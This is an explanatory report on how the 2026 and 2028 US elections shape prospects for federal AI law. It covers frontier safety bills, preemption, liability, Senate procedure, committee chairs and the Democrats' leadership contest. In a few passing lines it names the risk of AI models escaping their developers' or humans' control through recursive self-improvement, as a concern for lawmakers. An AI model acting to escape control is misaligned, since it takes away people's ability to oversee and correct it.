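# How the 2026 and 2028 elections could decide federal AI legislation in the United States

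## What kinds of AI law are at stake, and how can an election change their chances?

On November 3, 2026, American voters gave Democrats majorities in the House of Representatives and the Senate. Donald Trump, a Republican, remains president until January 2029. The next national election, in November 2028, will decide the presidency, every House seat and about a third of Senate seats. A federal law on artificial intelligence (AI) needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, or two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override a veto, so both elections affect what can pass. Republicans have had *unified government*, meaning control of the presidency and both chambers, since January 2025. *Divided government*, in which no party controls all three, begins when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

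### Safety rules, preemption and liability

Many of the bills in Congress concern *frontier models*, the most capable AI models of their time, and *frontier developers*, the companies that build them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A *frontier safety law* requires these developers to test, limit, disclose or report on their models because of catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. One such bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The bill would also require independent assessments, and the Office of Representative Obernolte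 stresses that it applies only to companies with large research budgets.

*Preemption* means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. A *federal floor* sets a minimum and lets states keep stricter rules, while a *federal ceiling* forbids stricter ones. If Congress required one safety report a year from each developer, California could still demand four under a floor but not under a ceiling. Congress can also clear away state rules without writing any of its own. A *state-law moratorium* does this for a time, by banning states for some years from making or enforcing AI laws. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Among the casualties, as Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported, would have been a California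 law that makes AI companies disclose summaries of their training data. (A *data center moratorium* is a separate matter: a temporary halt to building the large computing sites on which AI runs.)

A *liability law* determines when people harmed by AI can make its developer or user pay damages. Suppose criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital's computers and patients are harmed. Under a negligence rule, the patients would have to prove that the developer had been careless. Under strict liability, the developer would owe damages however careful it had been. A liability shield would block the suit. A liability law can therefore help either side, and each version has powerful backers. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wants to hold developers liable for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*).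 The White House has moved the other way. The legislative framework it sent to Congress in March 2026 covers liability protections as well as preemption, according to the law firm Proskauer.

### Why each side can block the other

Companies that sell the same model in every state would rather follow one national rule than fifty state ones. Safety advocates want binding, enforceable duties, and many of them value state laws because Congress has passed nothing to replace them. Most bills need votes from both parties in the Senate, so a bill that only overrides state laws tends to fail because too few Democrats support it, and a bill that only adds duties tends to fail because too few Republicans do. The obvious compromise is a single bill that includes both the national rule companies want and the duties advocates want.

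Obernolte and Trahan tried this kind of compromise in a 2026 draft. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had long favored preemption and had supported a 2025 moratorium that would have replaced most AI-specific state laws with essentially nothing. In the 2026 draft, he accepted substantial federal policies in return for preemption, and Trahan, who wanted more oversight of AI, accepted preemption. The institute called the result a true compromise, but groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed it.

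Much of that opposition was to the bill's terms. The institute advised Congress to reject the draft but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would make an excellent first step. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak. People who set conditions like these are still bargaining, and an election can change what they can demand.

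Liability complicates the deal because Americans mostly sue over injuries under state law. A broadly worded preemption clause could therefore also block lawsuits against developers, even if it never mentions lawsuits. A developer might well accept tougher safety duties in exchange for that protection, but for an injured person it could be the worst part of the bill.

Deadlock also has drawbacks, and who bears them depends on what the states do. While Congress does nothing, state laws stay in force. The more numerous and varied these laws are, the more a company should be willing to concede for a national rule. If the states pass little, safety advocates have more reason to compromise.

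### How a bill becomes law

Any member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, which normally goes to the committee in charge of its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can handle. The chair picks which bills get a hearing or a *markup*, a meeting where the committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. Chairs always come from the majority party, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains, and the party balance on each committee roughly matches the chamber's.

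In the House, the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills reach the floor. They can do this through the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate and has nine majority members and four minority members. A bill can then pass by a simple majority, so the minority has few ways to stop it if the majority party votes together.

Passing a bill is harder in the Senate. Its rules don't limit most debates, so senators who want to delay or kill a bill can keep it from reaching a final vote, which is called a *filibuster*. The Senate can end a filibuster through *cloture*. Sixteen senators sign a motion, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If three-fifths of all senators agree, normally 60 of 100, consideration is limited to 30 more hours. The final vote needs only a simple majority, but a bill with 55 supporters can be blocked before then because it lacks the 60 votes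 for cloture.

The 60-vote rule comes from the Senate, not the Constitution. The U.S. Senate's *About Filibusters and Cloture* traces it to 1917, when senators first allowed a two-thirds vote to end debate, and to 1975, when they lowered the threshold to three-fifths. In the 2010s they let a simple majority end debate on nominations. A future majority could do the same for legislation if enough of its members wanted to.

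Both chambers must pass identical text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. It rarely manages this, so its leaders usually have to accommodate the president while writing the bill.

Congress can shorten the path in two ways. The first is *reconciliation*, a budget procedure that caps Senate debate on a bill at 20 hours, so the bill can pass by a simple majority without a cloture vote. Since 1980 Congress has considered 29 reconciliation bills and enacted 24, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026). Reconciliation avoids the filibuster, but the president can still veto the bill, as presidents have done four times.

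Reconciliation also suits AI law badly. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to its real purpose. If the objection succeeds, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Keeping the provision takes 60 votes, the threshold that reconciliation is meant to avoid. A requirement that developers test their models would probably be removed, because it does not change federal spending. Sponsors could attach a fee, but opponents would then call the fee incidental. Preemption faces the same difficulty. The House still put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into its version of the 2025 budget bill, but, as WashU Law's *Comprehensive Schemes* notes, the final act left it out.

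The other bypass is a *must-pass bill*, which Congress passes every year and to which members attach unrelated measures. The usual choice is the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defense policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) reports that the 2025 act was the 64th in 64 years, that it ran to 794 pages, and that members often use the bill to carry legislation from other committees. An AI measure attached to the defense bill doesn't need a separate floor vote. The whole package still has to pass the Senate and get past the president, but opponents of the AI measure must decide whether stopping it is worth delaying defense policy. The leaders who negotiate the final text must also agree to include the measure, and a determined opponent among them can keep it out.

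### Four routes from an election to a law

An election most obviously changes the law by changing who holds the seats and the committee chairs. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has decided which AI bills the Senate Commerce Committee took up as its chair, and a Democrat will make that decision from January. A majority also gives a party powers that need no new law. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) lists investigations, leverage in spending negotiations and the ability to block the president's nominees.

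Senate Democrats also have to choose a majority leader, and AI has become an issue in that contest. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that the next leader will play "an outsized role" on AI and needs a plan from the first day. The leader can schedule an AI bill ahead of others, which matters when floor time is scarce, but has few formal tools for forcing a vote and usually has to negotiate with the minority. Hickenlooper's estimate of up to 56 Democratic seats falls short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, so the leader would still need Republican votes.

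The presidency matters even when the president vetoes nothing, because members write bills with the veto in mind. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any AI bill must survive an administration that prefers light regulation, and welcomes this as a reason to write a modest one. Hashim (2026), who writes the AI policy newsletter *Transformer*, instead expects a strong frontier safety law in the first months of 2027. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim argues that the election defeat could lead Trump to sign a bill that would have been unthinkable a year earlier. Both wrote within two weeks of the election, before the new Congress had produced a bill or drawn a veto threat.

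Campaign money can influence members of Congress even when they keep their seats. A *super PAC* is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It may not give money to candidates, so it buys advertising for or against them. If even one sponsor of an AI bill faces millions of dollars in hostile advertisements, colleagues will hesitate to sponsor the next one. This effect depends on what members believe the money can do, and the 2026 results may have changed that. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), in *Time*, reported that super PACs friendly to the industry struggled to turn spending into victories. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) noted that Tomorrow Together, a committee that backs supporters of AI and data center regulation, won all six races in which it spent. Hashim concludes that members will fear the industry's money less.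 That is plausible, but a winning record proves little about what the money did, because a committee can choose candidates who were going to win anyway.

Members also act on what they think voters care about. *Salience* is how much an issue matters to people when they choose a candidate. Someone can favor strict AI rules but vote based on the price of groceries, so a politician can ignore that person's view of AI without losing their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. More people said the same of other issues, including corruption and the cost of living. Hiscott and Hendrycks work for an organization that campaigns on AI risk, but they still consider the effect on the results unclear. Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

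Politicians can respond to an issue before anyone knows how many votes it moved. In his letter, Hickenlooper treats the two years before the presidential election as an audition for Democrats and names AI safety as one of three things they must deliver, along with affordability and accountability. If enough senators in either party come to believe that voters care about AI safety, AI bills will get floor time and cosponsors whether or not those senators are right.

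### The starting point on election day

By November 3, 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. In mid-September, Roll Call had found no AI safety bill with a critical mass of support. But California, New York and Illinois had all passed frontier AI safety laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison that runs to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice had become law.

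The White House relied on executive orders, which direct federal agencies, and on voluntary commitments from companies. An order of December 11, 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and tied federal broadband money to states' restraint in regulating AI (The Next Web, 2026). Six months later, Fortune (2026) found no sign that the administration had sued a state over its AI law or withheld any money. In June 2026, Trump signed another order that has federal agencies review new frontier models before release if the developers agree.

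## What did the 2026 midterm elections change in Congress?

Democrats will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 260 of 435 House seats when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. Early reports gave lower figures because states were still counting. As of November 8, *So, About That Election* (Washington Policy Review, 2026) gave Democrats at least 54 Senate seats and 254 House seats, with two Senate and 19 House races undecided. Democrats later won both Senate races and at least six of the House races.

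Democrats secured their 260th House seat on December 3, after a recount in Minnesota, as Lee reported in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (2026). They had 214 before the election. Republicans now have 173. The last two seats are in Louisiana, which holds runoffs on December 12, according to Skinner's *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (2026), so the final Democratic total will be between 260 and 262. No party has won a majority this large since 1990, when Democrats took 267 seats.

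The size of the majority matters because Democrats disagree about AI. If every member votes, a bill needs 218 votes to pass the House, so Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, can lose 42 Democrats and still pass a bill without Republican help. Michele Swers, a political scientist at Georgetown University, told Lee that narrow majorities let small groups within a party "wield a lot of influence". A dozen Democrats who think an AI bill is too strict or too weak will have much less power to stop it than in a closely divided House.

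In the Senate, Democrats needed a net gain of four seats for a majority. They gained nine, all from Republicans:

| State | Democratic winner | Republican opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Mary Peltola | Senator Dan Sullivan |
| Iowa | Josh Turek | Representative Ashley Hinson |
| Kansas | Adam Hamilton | Senator Roger Marshall |
| Maine | Troy Jackson | Senator Susan Collins |
| Mississippi | Scott Colom | Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith |
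| North Carolina | Roy Cooper | Michael Whatley, former Republican national chair |
| Ohio | Sherrod Brown | Senator Jon Husted |
| South Carolina | Annie Andrews | Senator Darline Graham |
| Texas | James Talarico | Ken Paxton, state attorney general |

The last Senate results came from Mississippi and Alaska. PBS News reported Scott Colom's win in Mississippi on November 11 (*Scott Colom wins Senate election in Mississippi*, 2026), and the Associated Press called Alaska for Mary Peltola on November 17. Alaska certified its result on November 23, with 144,486 votes for Peltola and 131,965 for Sullivan (Gooding, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*, 2026). The Democrats' total of 56 seats includes two senators who caucus with the party but don't belong to it (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026).

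Trump carried all nine of these states except Maine in 2024, and Kansas had not elected a Democratic senator since 1932. Many of the new senators from Republican-leaning states are moderates, so not every seat the Democrats gained is a vote for the strictest AI bills. The caucus is still four votes short of cloture.

### What a majority can do

From January 3, Democrats will control the floor schedule and chair every committee. Bracy notes in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that the chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents.

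Democrats have so far only been able to request information from the administration. In August 2026, five Democratic senators wrote to ask how it decides who may use advanced AI models, the Washington Examiner reported in *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). Officials could ignore that letter, but from January a Democratic committee chair can put the same questions in a subpoena.

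If a witness defies a subpoena, Congress can vote to hold the witness in contempt, but it normally relies on the Justice Department to prosecute. Because that department answers to the president, a cabinet secretary can resist more safely than a technology company can.

### The incoming chairs

A party usually chooses as committee chair the member who led its side of the committee in the previous Congress, so Maria Cantwell of Washington is in line to chair Senate Commerce, which covers technology and consumer protection. In October 2026 she published six principles for governing frontier AI, including a federal role in testing models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). She and Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, also wrote a letter urging the White House to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and to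 cyberattacks that use AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

Frank Pallone of New Jersey is in line to lead the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Bracy reports that he promises a "bold agenda" to "rein in Big Tech". In 2025 he led the committee's Democrats in opposing the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Manny Rutinel, a primary author of Colorado's AI Act, defeated Gabe Evans, a Republican who sat on the committee. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the Washington office of the privacy association IAPP, told Bracy he would not be surprised to see Rutinel join the committee.

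Four other committees could shape an AI bill. If the senior Democrats from the start of the last Congress move up, three of them will have these chairs:

- **Senate Finance**, which handles taxes and trade: Ron Wyden of Oregon. He has repeatedly sponsored the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make companies assess the effects of software that makes important decisions about people, such as whether they get a loan.
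- **House Science**, which oversees federal research and standards: Zoe Lofgren of California. In 2024 she opposed SB 1047, a California frontier safety bill that the governor later vetoed, partly because she thought it focused too much on hypothetical risks.
- **House Judiciary**, which handles the civil courts: Jamie Raskin of Maryland. The committee would have a strong claim to any liability law.

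The Senate Judiciary Committee will have a new leader because Dick Durbin of Illinois, its senior Democrat, did not seek reelection. In 2025, Durbin and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to let people sue AI developers over defective products. The next chair will decide whether the committee considers the bill.

Lofgren's record shows that a Democratic committee chair does not guarantee a strict law. She objected to a bill that many safety advocates supported, and her committee would probably claim a say over any federal testing body.

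### Schumer against Van Hollen

Van Hollen entered the race for Senate majority leader on November 12, challenging Schumer, who had led the Democrats for about a decade. A week later, Senator Hickenlooper sent both men a letter, which his office published, asking for a plan covering outside evaluation of AI models, cyber and biological risks, and rules for holding companies accountable. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little human involvement.

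Van Hollen held a news conference the same day. He wanted mandatory safeguards, liability for harm, and new procedures to keep bills from stalling when powerful companies oppose them, according to Popli's *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (2026). He said the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI.

Van Hollen then sent Hickenlooper a written reply that, in Giella's summary, proposed three steps. The first was to move bipartisan bills on AI safety, affordability and national security through the Senate, including some that would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies. The second was to create a joint committee on AI, with members from both parties, to develop further legislation. The third was to empower existing committees to oversee the industry. Van Hollen also wanted to ban self-improvement that could let AI agents escape human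 control, and to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until lawmakers closed it in 1995.

Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had spent months working with the incoming chairs on an AI agenda and wanted to "hit the ground running" in January. The spokesperson promised "comprehensive legislation" on risks to national security, workers and consumers. That was less specific than Van Hollen's plan, and in the excerpts Giella quotes, the spokesperson did not commit Schumer to mandatory evaluation or liability.

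Senate Democrats reelected Schumer as their leader on December 1 by 38 votes to 12 in a secret ballot, according to Kight's *Schumer reelected as Senate Dem leader* (2026). The caucus has 56 members, and ABC News could not establish whether the other six abstained or were absent (*Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026).

The leadership vote is weak evidence about what senators want on AI. MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) reports that the two candidates agree on most issues and that Van Hollen mainly argued for a new face. Schumer's allies pointed to his campaign strategy, candidate recruitment and experience dealing with Trump. Some senators kept quiet while negotiating over committee seats. Two who backed Van Hollen explained their votes in Lee's *The Senators Who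 Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (2026). Peter Welch of Vermont cited voters' wish for "meaningful change", and Ed Markey of Massachusetts said the caucus needed a choice of leader.

The contest still got Schumer's office to publicly promise an AI bill, and he now leads a caucus in which at least a fifth of the members voted for someone else. After the vote, Van Hollen told reporters that Democrats agreed on changing how Congress does business and would do it. ABC News reported that Schumer spoke of the new red-state members bringing economic change with "a mid-American flavor." Those members may care more about prices than about catastrophic risk, and their votes will matter when Schumer decides what goes to the floor first.

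### Would a new AI committee speed things up?

Several Democrats want Congress to create a committee just for AI. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico proposed a bipartisan Senate select committee in September, arguing that Congress needs a dedicated institution to keep pace with the technology, as Keith reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (2026). Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked Senate leaders for one too. His office said it should hold hearings on national security and study AI's effects on workers, children, elections, infrastructure and energy. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants a committee with its own power and resources that would "complement" the existing ones. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wants a joint committee that would include House members.

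All four think the present arrangement is too slow. Van Hollen points out that AI touches the work of every standing committee in the Senate. A bill that covers testing, chips and lawsuits could need the cooperation of several chairs, each with other priorities. A single committee could negotiate the whole package and build an expert staff.

Ted Cruz, the outgoing Commerce chair, and some of the incoming Democratic chairs are doubtful about creating a new committee. It would need members, staff and rules before it could do anything, while Commerce can hold a hearing in its first weeks. A Senate select committee would require a resolution, which senators can filibuster. A joint committee would also need the House to agree.

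The new committee's influence will depend largely on whether it can send bills to the floor. Some select committees, such as the one the House created in 2023 on competition with China, can hold hearings but don't have this power. An AI committee without it would have to hand any bill it drafted to Cantwell and other chairs. A committee with it would take work away from those chairs, who would probably resist.

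The doubters have the better argument about speed for a bill in early 2027, because committees with the necessary authority already exist, and so do drafts. A new panel would be more useful for later laws that respond to models that do not exist yet. Van Hollen's plan is compatible with this, since it begins with existing bipartisan bills. Schumer's office has described an agenda built with the incoming chairs, and his earlier work on AI also went through the standing committees. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating in late November how to set guardrails quickly.

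### The investigations Democrats have announced

Tech Policy Press keeps a list of the inquiries lawmakers say they will pursue. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) groups them into ten categories, including AI companies, data centers, surveillance and the White House's ties to industry.

The chipmaker Nvidia dominated the list in late November. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned, and the board brought him back on November 23 after Trump pressed for it. Lawmakers were already asking whether Nvidia had complied with export controls, the rules that restrict sales of advanced chips to countries such as China. Democrats have called for inquiries into several parts of the affair:

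- Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the Commerce Department. Schumer made a similar pledge.
- Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts wants to know which senior officials supported Huang's return and what they told the board.
- Andy Kim of New Jersey wants sworn testimony from Huang, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.
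- Gallego wants Congress to look at who held or traded Nvidia stock before the announcement.

Some Republicans, including Senator John Curtis of Utah and the chairs of three House committees, have asked similar questions. But the change of control will still affect who has to answer them. Lutnick came off the witness list for a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, when Republicans ran the committee. A Democratic chair could subpoena him.

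Other inquiries are less certain. Pallone has been looking into personalized pricing, in which companies use data about customers to charge them different prices. Bracy expects Democrats to question technology executives and examine how federal agencies buy and use AI. Omer Tene, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, predicts "intense scrutiny" of the Federal Trade Commission, including its decisions not to bring cases. These forecasts date from the day after the election, before any Democratic chair had issued a subpoena.

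### Do hearings help to pass laws?

Investigations suit a party that controls Congress but not the White House, because a subpoena needs neither 60 Senate votes nor the president's signature. But they could also take the place of legislation. A televised confrontation with an AI executive shows voters that Democrats are doing something, and it is much easier to arrange than a deal with Republicans. The members and staff who prepare for it are often the ones who would have to write the bill.

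Schumer's last attempt at an AI law shows how fact-finding can use up a Congress's time. In July 2023 he predicted a legislative package within "months", with contributions from each committee, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. He then held nine private "AI Insight Forums" for senators, with technology executives among the guests. In May 2024 he and three other senators published a report that recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards (Jalonick, 2024). By then the Congress had less than eight months left, and no comprehensive law followed.

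Bills on deceptive election content, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed despite support from both parties. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026), Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, argue that closed-door hearings were part of the problem. Without public hearings, they say, neither the press nor voters understood the proposals or the need to act.

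Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations. The two explanations can both be true, but public hearings alone would not have been enough to pass a bill, because Republicans controlled the House at the time and could have blocked it. The case for public hearings is stronger now that Democrats control both chambers and need to win over only a few Republican senators. Those senators may find it harder to oppose a rule after their constituents have heard the evidence for it.

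The subject of a hearing also affects what legislation can follow. The Nvidia inquiry could plausibly lead to a law on chips, because it has Republican support and lawmakers are already considering export controls for the annual defense bill. It would do little for a frontier safety law, because evidence of smuggled chips doesn't show how developers test their models. Democrats say they want to go further, as Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported on December 4. To do so, they would need hearings on the models themselves and a bill ready for markup soon afterwards.

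## How many Republican votes, and whose signature, does an AI bill need in 2027 and 2028?

A bill that every Democrat supports needs four Republican votes in the Senate, and none in the House, to reach Trump's desk. If he vetoes it, Democrats need 11 Republican senators and 28 to 30 Republican representatives, depending on the Louisiana runoffs, to override the veto.

| Type of bill | Senate votes | Republicans needed | House votes | Republicans needed |
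|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation bill that Trump signs | 51 | 0 | 218 | 0 |
| Ordinary bill that Trump signs | 60 | 4 | 218 | 0 |
| Bill that Trump vetoes | 67 | 11 | 290 | 28–30 |

These numbers assume that everyone votes and that no Democrat defects. At the two higher thresholds, each Democrat who votes no adds one to the number of Republicans needed. On a cloture vote, an absence has the same effect as a no vote, but on an override, absences lower the number of votes needed. If four Republicans were absent, 64 votes would be enough to override, and Democrats would need eight Republicans instead of 11.

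The election reduced the number of Republican votes Democrats need in each of these cases. When Democrats held 47 Senate seats, they needed 13 Republicans for cloture and 20 for an override, and a House override took 76 Republicans. But the 11 Republicans now needed for a Senate override are still a quarter of the party's members there. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Democrats Win Congress, Setting Up Divided Government* (2026) notes that neither chamber is close to a two-thirds Democratic majority. The article is about climate and energy bills, but the same vote thresholds apply to AI bills.

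### The pivotal politics model

Stanford political scientist Keith Krehbiel explained in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) why thresholds like these cause deadlock. His model leaves parties out. Each legislator has a favorite policy on a single line and votes for whichever option is closer to it. Legislators always choose between a bill and the *status quo*, the policy that continues if the bill fails.

To apply this to AI, we can rank the 100 senators from 1, who wants the strictest federal rules, to 100, who wants the lightest. We assume for now that every Democrat wants stricter rules than any Republican, so Democrats are numbers 1 to 56 and Republicans are numbers 57 to 100.

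A bill to make the rules stricter gains supporters starting from the strict end of the line. Senator 60, the fourth Republican, casts the vote that ends a filibuster. Krehbiel calls this senator the *filibuster pivot*. If senator 60 prefers the status quo, so do the 40 senators further along, and together those 41 can block the bill. If the president vetoes the bill, the deciding vote to override it comes from senator 67, the 11th Republican and the *veto pivot*.

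Support for a bill to loosen the rules builds from the other end. The bill needs all 44 Republicans and 16 Democrats to reach 60 votes, so its filibuster pivot is senator 41.

Suppose that Trump wants lighter rules than senator 67 does, and that existing policy lies between the preferred policies of senators 41 and 67. If Congress tries to make the rules stricter, Trump vetoes the bill. Senators 67 to 100 also oppose the change, and their 34 votes sustain the veto. If Congress tries to make the rules lighter, senators 1 to 41 filibuster. Neither change can pass, even if 59 senators want it. Krehbiel calls this stretch of the line the *gridlock interval*.

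A policy outside the interval can change, and the distances determine how far. Take a scale from 0, meaning no federal duties for frontier developers, to 10, meaning that a developer needs a government license for every frontier model. If the status quo is 0, a senator whose favorite is 3 will accept anything up to 6, because 6 is no further from 3 than 0 is. Here is an example with invented numbers:

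- Senator 60 has a favorite of 3 and accepts a bill up to 6.
- Senator 67 has a favorite of 2 and accepts a bill up to 4.
- Trump has a favorite of 1 and signs a bill up to 2.

Democrats who want a bill at 8 can get one at 4. Trump would veto it, but the 67th senator would vote to override him, provided the 290th representative would too. Sixty senators would accept a bill at 6, but Trump would veto it and the override would fail. If Trump's preferred bill moved from 1 to 2.5, he would sign one at 5. A modest shift in what the president wants can therefore help a bill as much as gaining several Senate seats.

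In the model, no bill passes if both Trump and senator 67 want no federal duties. A bill therefore needs either Trump or the 11th most willing Republican senator to prefer some federal rule to none.

### What the model leaves out

The fourth Republican to support an AI bill may not be the fourth most moderate Republican overall, because positions on AI don't follow a single left-right scale. A Republican might want strict testing, no preemption and more lawsuits, while a Democrat might accept preemption in return for modest testing. Josh Hawley of Missouri is conservative on most issues, yet he has sponsored a bill to let people sue AI developers.

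A bill can also fail because of unrelated provisions. In September 2026, Senate Democrats blocked a Republican-led bill to limit lawmakers' stock trades, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block bill to limit lawmakers' stock trades*. They said its restrictions were too weak, and they also objected to its voter ID provision. An AI bill that combined frontier safety with an unrelated subject would likewise give senators another reason to vote no.

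Krehbiel's model also leaves out party leaders. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue in *Setting the Agenda* (2005) that the majority party's main power is to keep bills it dislikes off the floor. A bill that only overrides state AI laws might get 16 Democratic votes in the Senate, but Schumer would first have to schedule it.

The model also assumes politicians care only about policy. Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty, in *The Politics of Blame* (2001), describe a Congress that sends the president a bill because he will veto it, so that voters see him as extreme. Democrats could decide that a vetoed AI bill would help them more in the 2028 campaign than a weak AI law would.

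The status quo also shifts without Congress acting. Krehbiel allows for this, since an outside shock can move existing policy out of the gridlock interval. The status quo on AI shifts constantly, because the absence of federal rules has different consequences as models become more capable, and state legislatures keep adding laws of their own. Even without anyone losing an election, a serious accident could persuade senator 67 that the status quo of 0 is no longer acceptable.

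The 2026 results shifted the pivotal votes, though probably less than one would expect from the seat count. Some of the new red-state Democrats may want lighter AI rules than Susan Collins did, and Collins was one of the Republicans most willing to work with Democrats before she lost her seat.

### Do divided governments pass major laws?

Divided governments have passed about as many important laws as unified governments, according to the best-known study. David Mayhew, a political scientist at Yale, counted important federal laws from 1947 to 1990 for *Divided We Govern* (1991). He first used journalists' year-end reviews of Congress to find laws that people considered important at the time, then used histories by policy specialists to find laws that proved important later.

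Mayhew counted 267 laws in total. Unified governments passed an average of 12.8 per two-year Congress, and divided governments passed 11.7. One explanation, from Krehbiel's model, is that unified governments rarely have 60 senators from one party, so they usually need opposition votes as well.

Counts of laws passed leave out the bills that failed. Sarah Binder, in *The Dynamics of Legislative Gridlock* (1999), used newspaper editorials to list the issues facing each Congress and calculated the share that went unresolved. By that measure, divided government made deadlock worse. William Howell and colleagues, in *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress* (2000), sorted postwar laws by importance and found that divided government reduced the number of landmark laws by about 30% but did not reduce the number one step below landmark. A first federal law on frontier models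 could fall into either category, depending on how much it requires.

Mayhew's period also includes years when the parties in Congress overlapped far more than they do now. In *Non-Party Government* (2019), James Curry and Frances Lee tested whether today's more disciplined majorities can pass laws without the other party's support. They examined the votes on every law enacted from 1973 to 2016, analyzed landmark laws separately, and tracked what happened to the priorities that majority leaders announced from 1985 onward.

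Research on Congress has found that laws in recent Congresses passed with nearly as much bipartisan support as in the 1970s. Majority parties failed on about half of their priorities. When they succeeded, they usually had support from a majority of the other party in at least one chamber and the endorsement of at least one of its top leaders.

The figure of four Republicans is therefore a little misleading, because although four is the legal minimum, senators seldom cross over in such small groups on a major bill. If an AI bill followed the usual pattern, 23 of the 44 Senate Republicans or about 88 House Republicans would support it. With 23 Republicans, the bill would have 79 Senate votes, well above the 67 needed to override a veto. The findings describe laws that passed, so they don't prove that a narrow coalition is impossible, but they suggest that Democrats should negotiate with Republican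 leaders as well as look for four Republican senators willing to cross over.

The nearest precedent for 2027 is probably 2007. Democrats had just won both chambers in a midterm, and a Republican president, George W. Bush, had two years left. In August 2008, after a series of toy recalls, Bush signed a law that required independent safety testing of children's products. It had passed the House 424 to 1 and the Senate 89 to 3. But in October 2007 he vetoed an expansion of children's health insurance that 67 senators had voted for. The House voted 273 to 156 to override the veto, 13 votes short of the number needed.

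Trump's vetoes have been hard to override in the House, even when a bill had no organized opposition. Both chambers passed a bill to help finish a Colorado water pipeline without a recorded vote. Trump vetoed it in December 2025, and the House voted 248 to 177 to override the next month, well short of the two-thirds required. Some Republicans who would let an AI bill pass quietly may not vote to override his veto.

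### What fits in a reconciliation bill

Reconciliation would let Senate Democrats pass a bill with 51 of their own votes. They would need 51 rather than 50 because Vice President JD Vance, a Republican, breaks ties. Both chambers must first adopt a budget resolution that tells committees to change spending, revenue or debt by set amounts. The resolution doesn't go to the president.

Budget reconciliation suits measures that are mainly about money. Congress could use it to fund a federal testing center for several years, tax large data centers or the revenue of AI companies, or pay for computing for university researchers. It could also attach conditions to federal grants. In 2025 the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on whether provisions comply with the Byrd rule, accepted a version of the moratorium on state AI laws that was tied to broadband money, but senators then voted to remove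 it.

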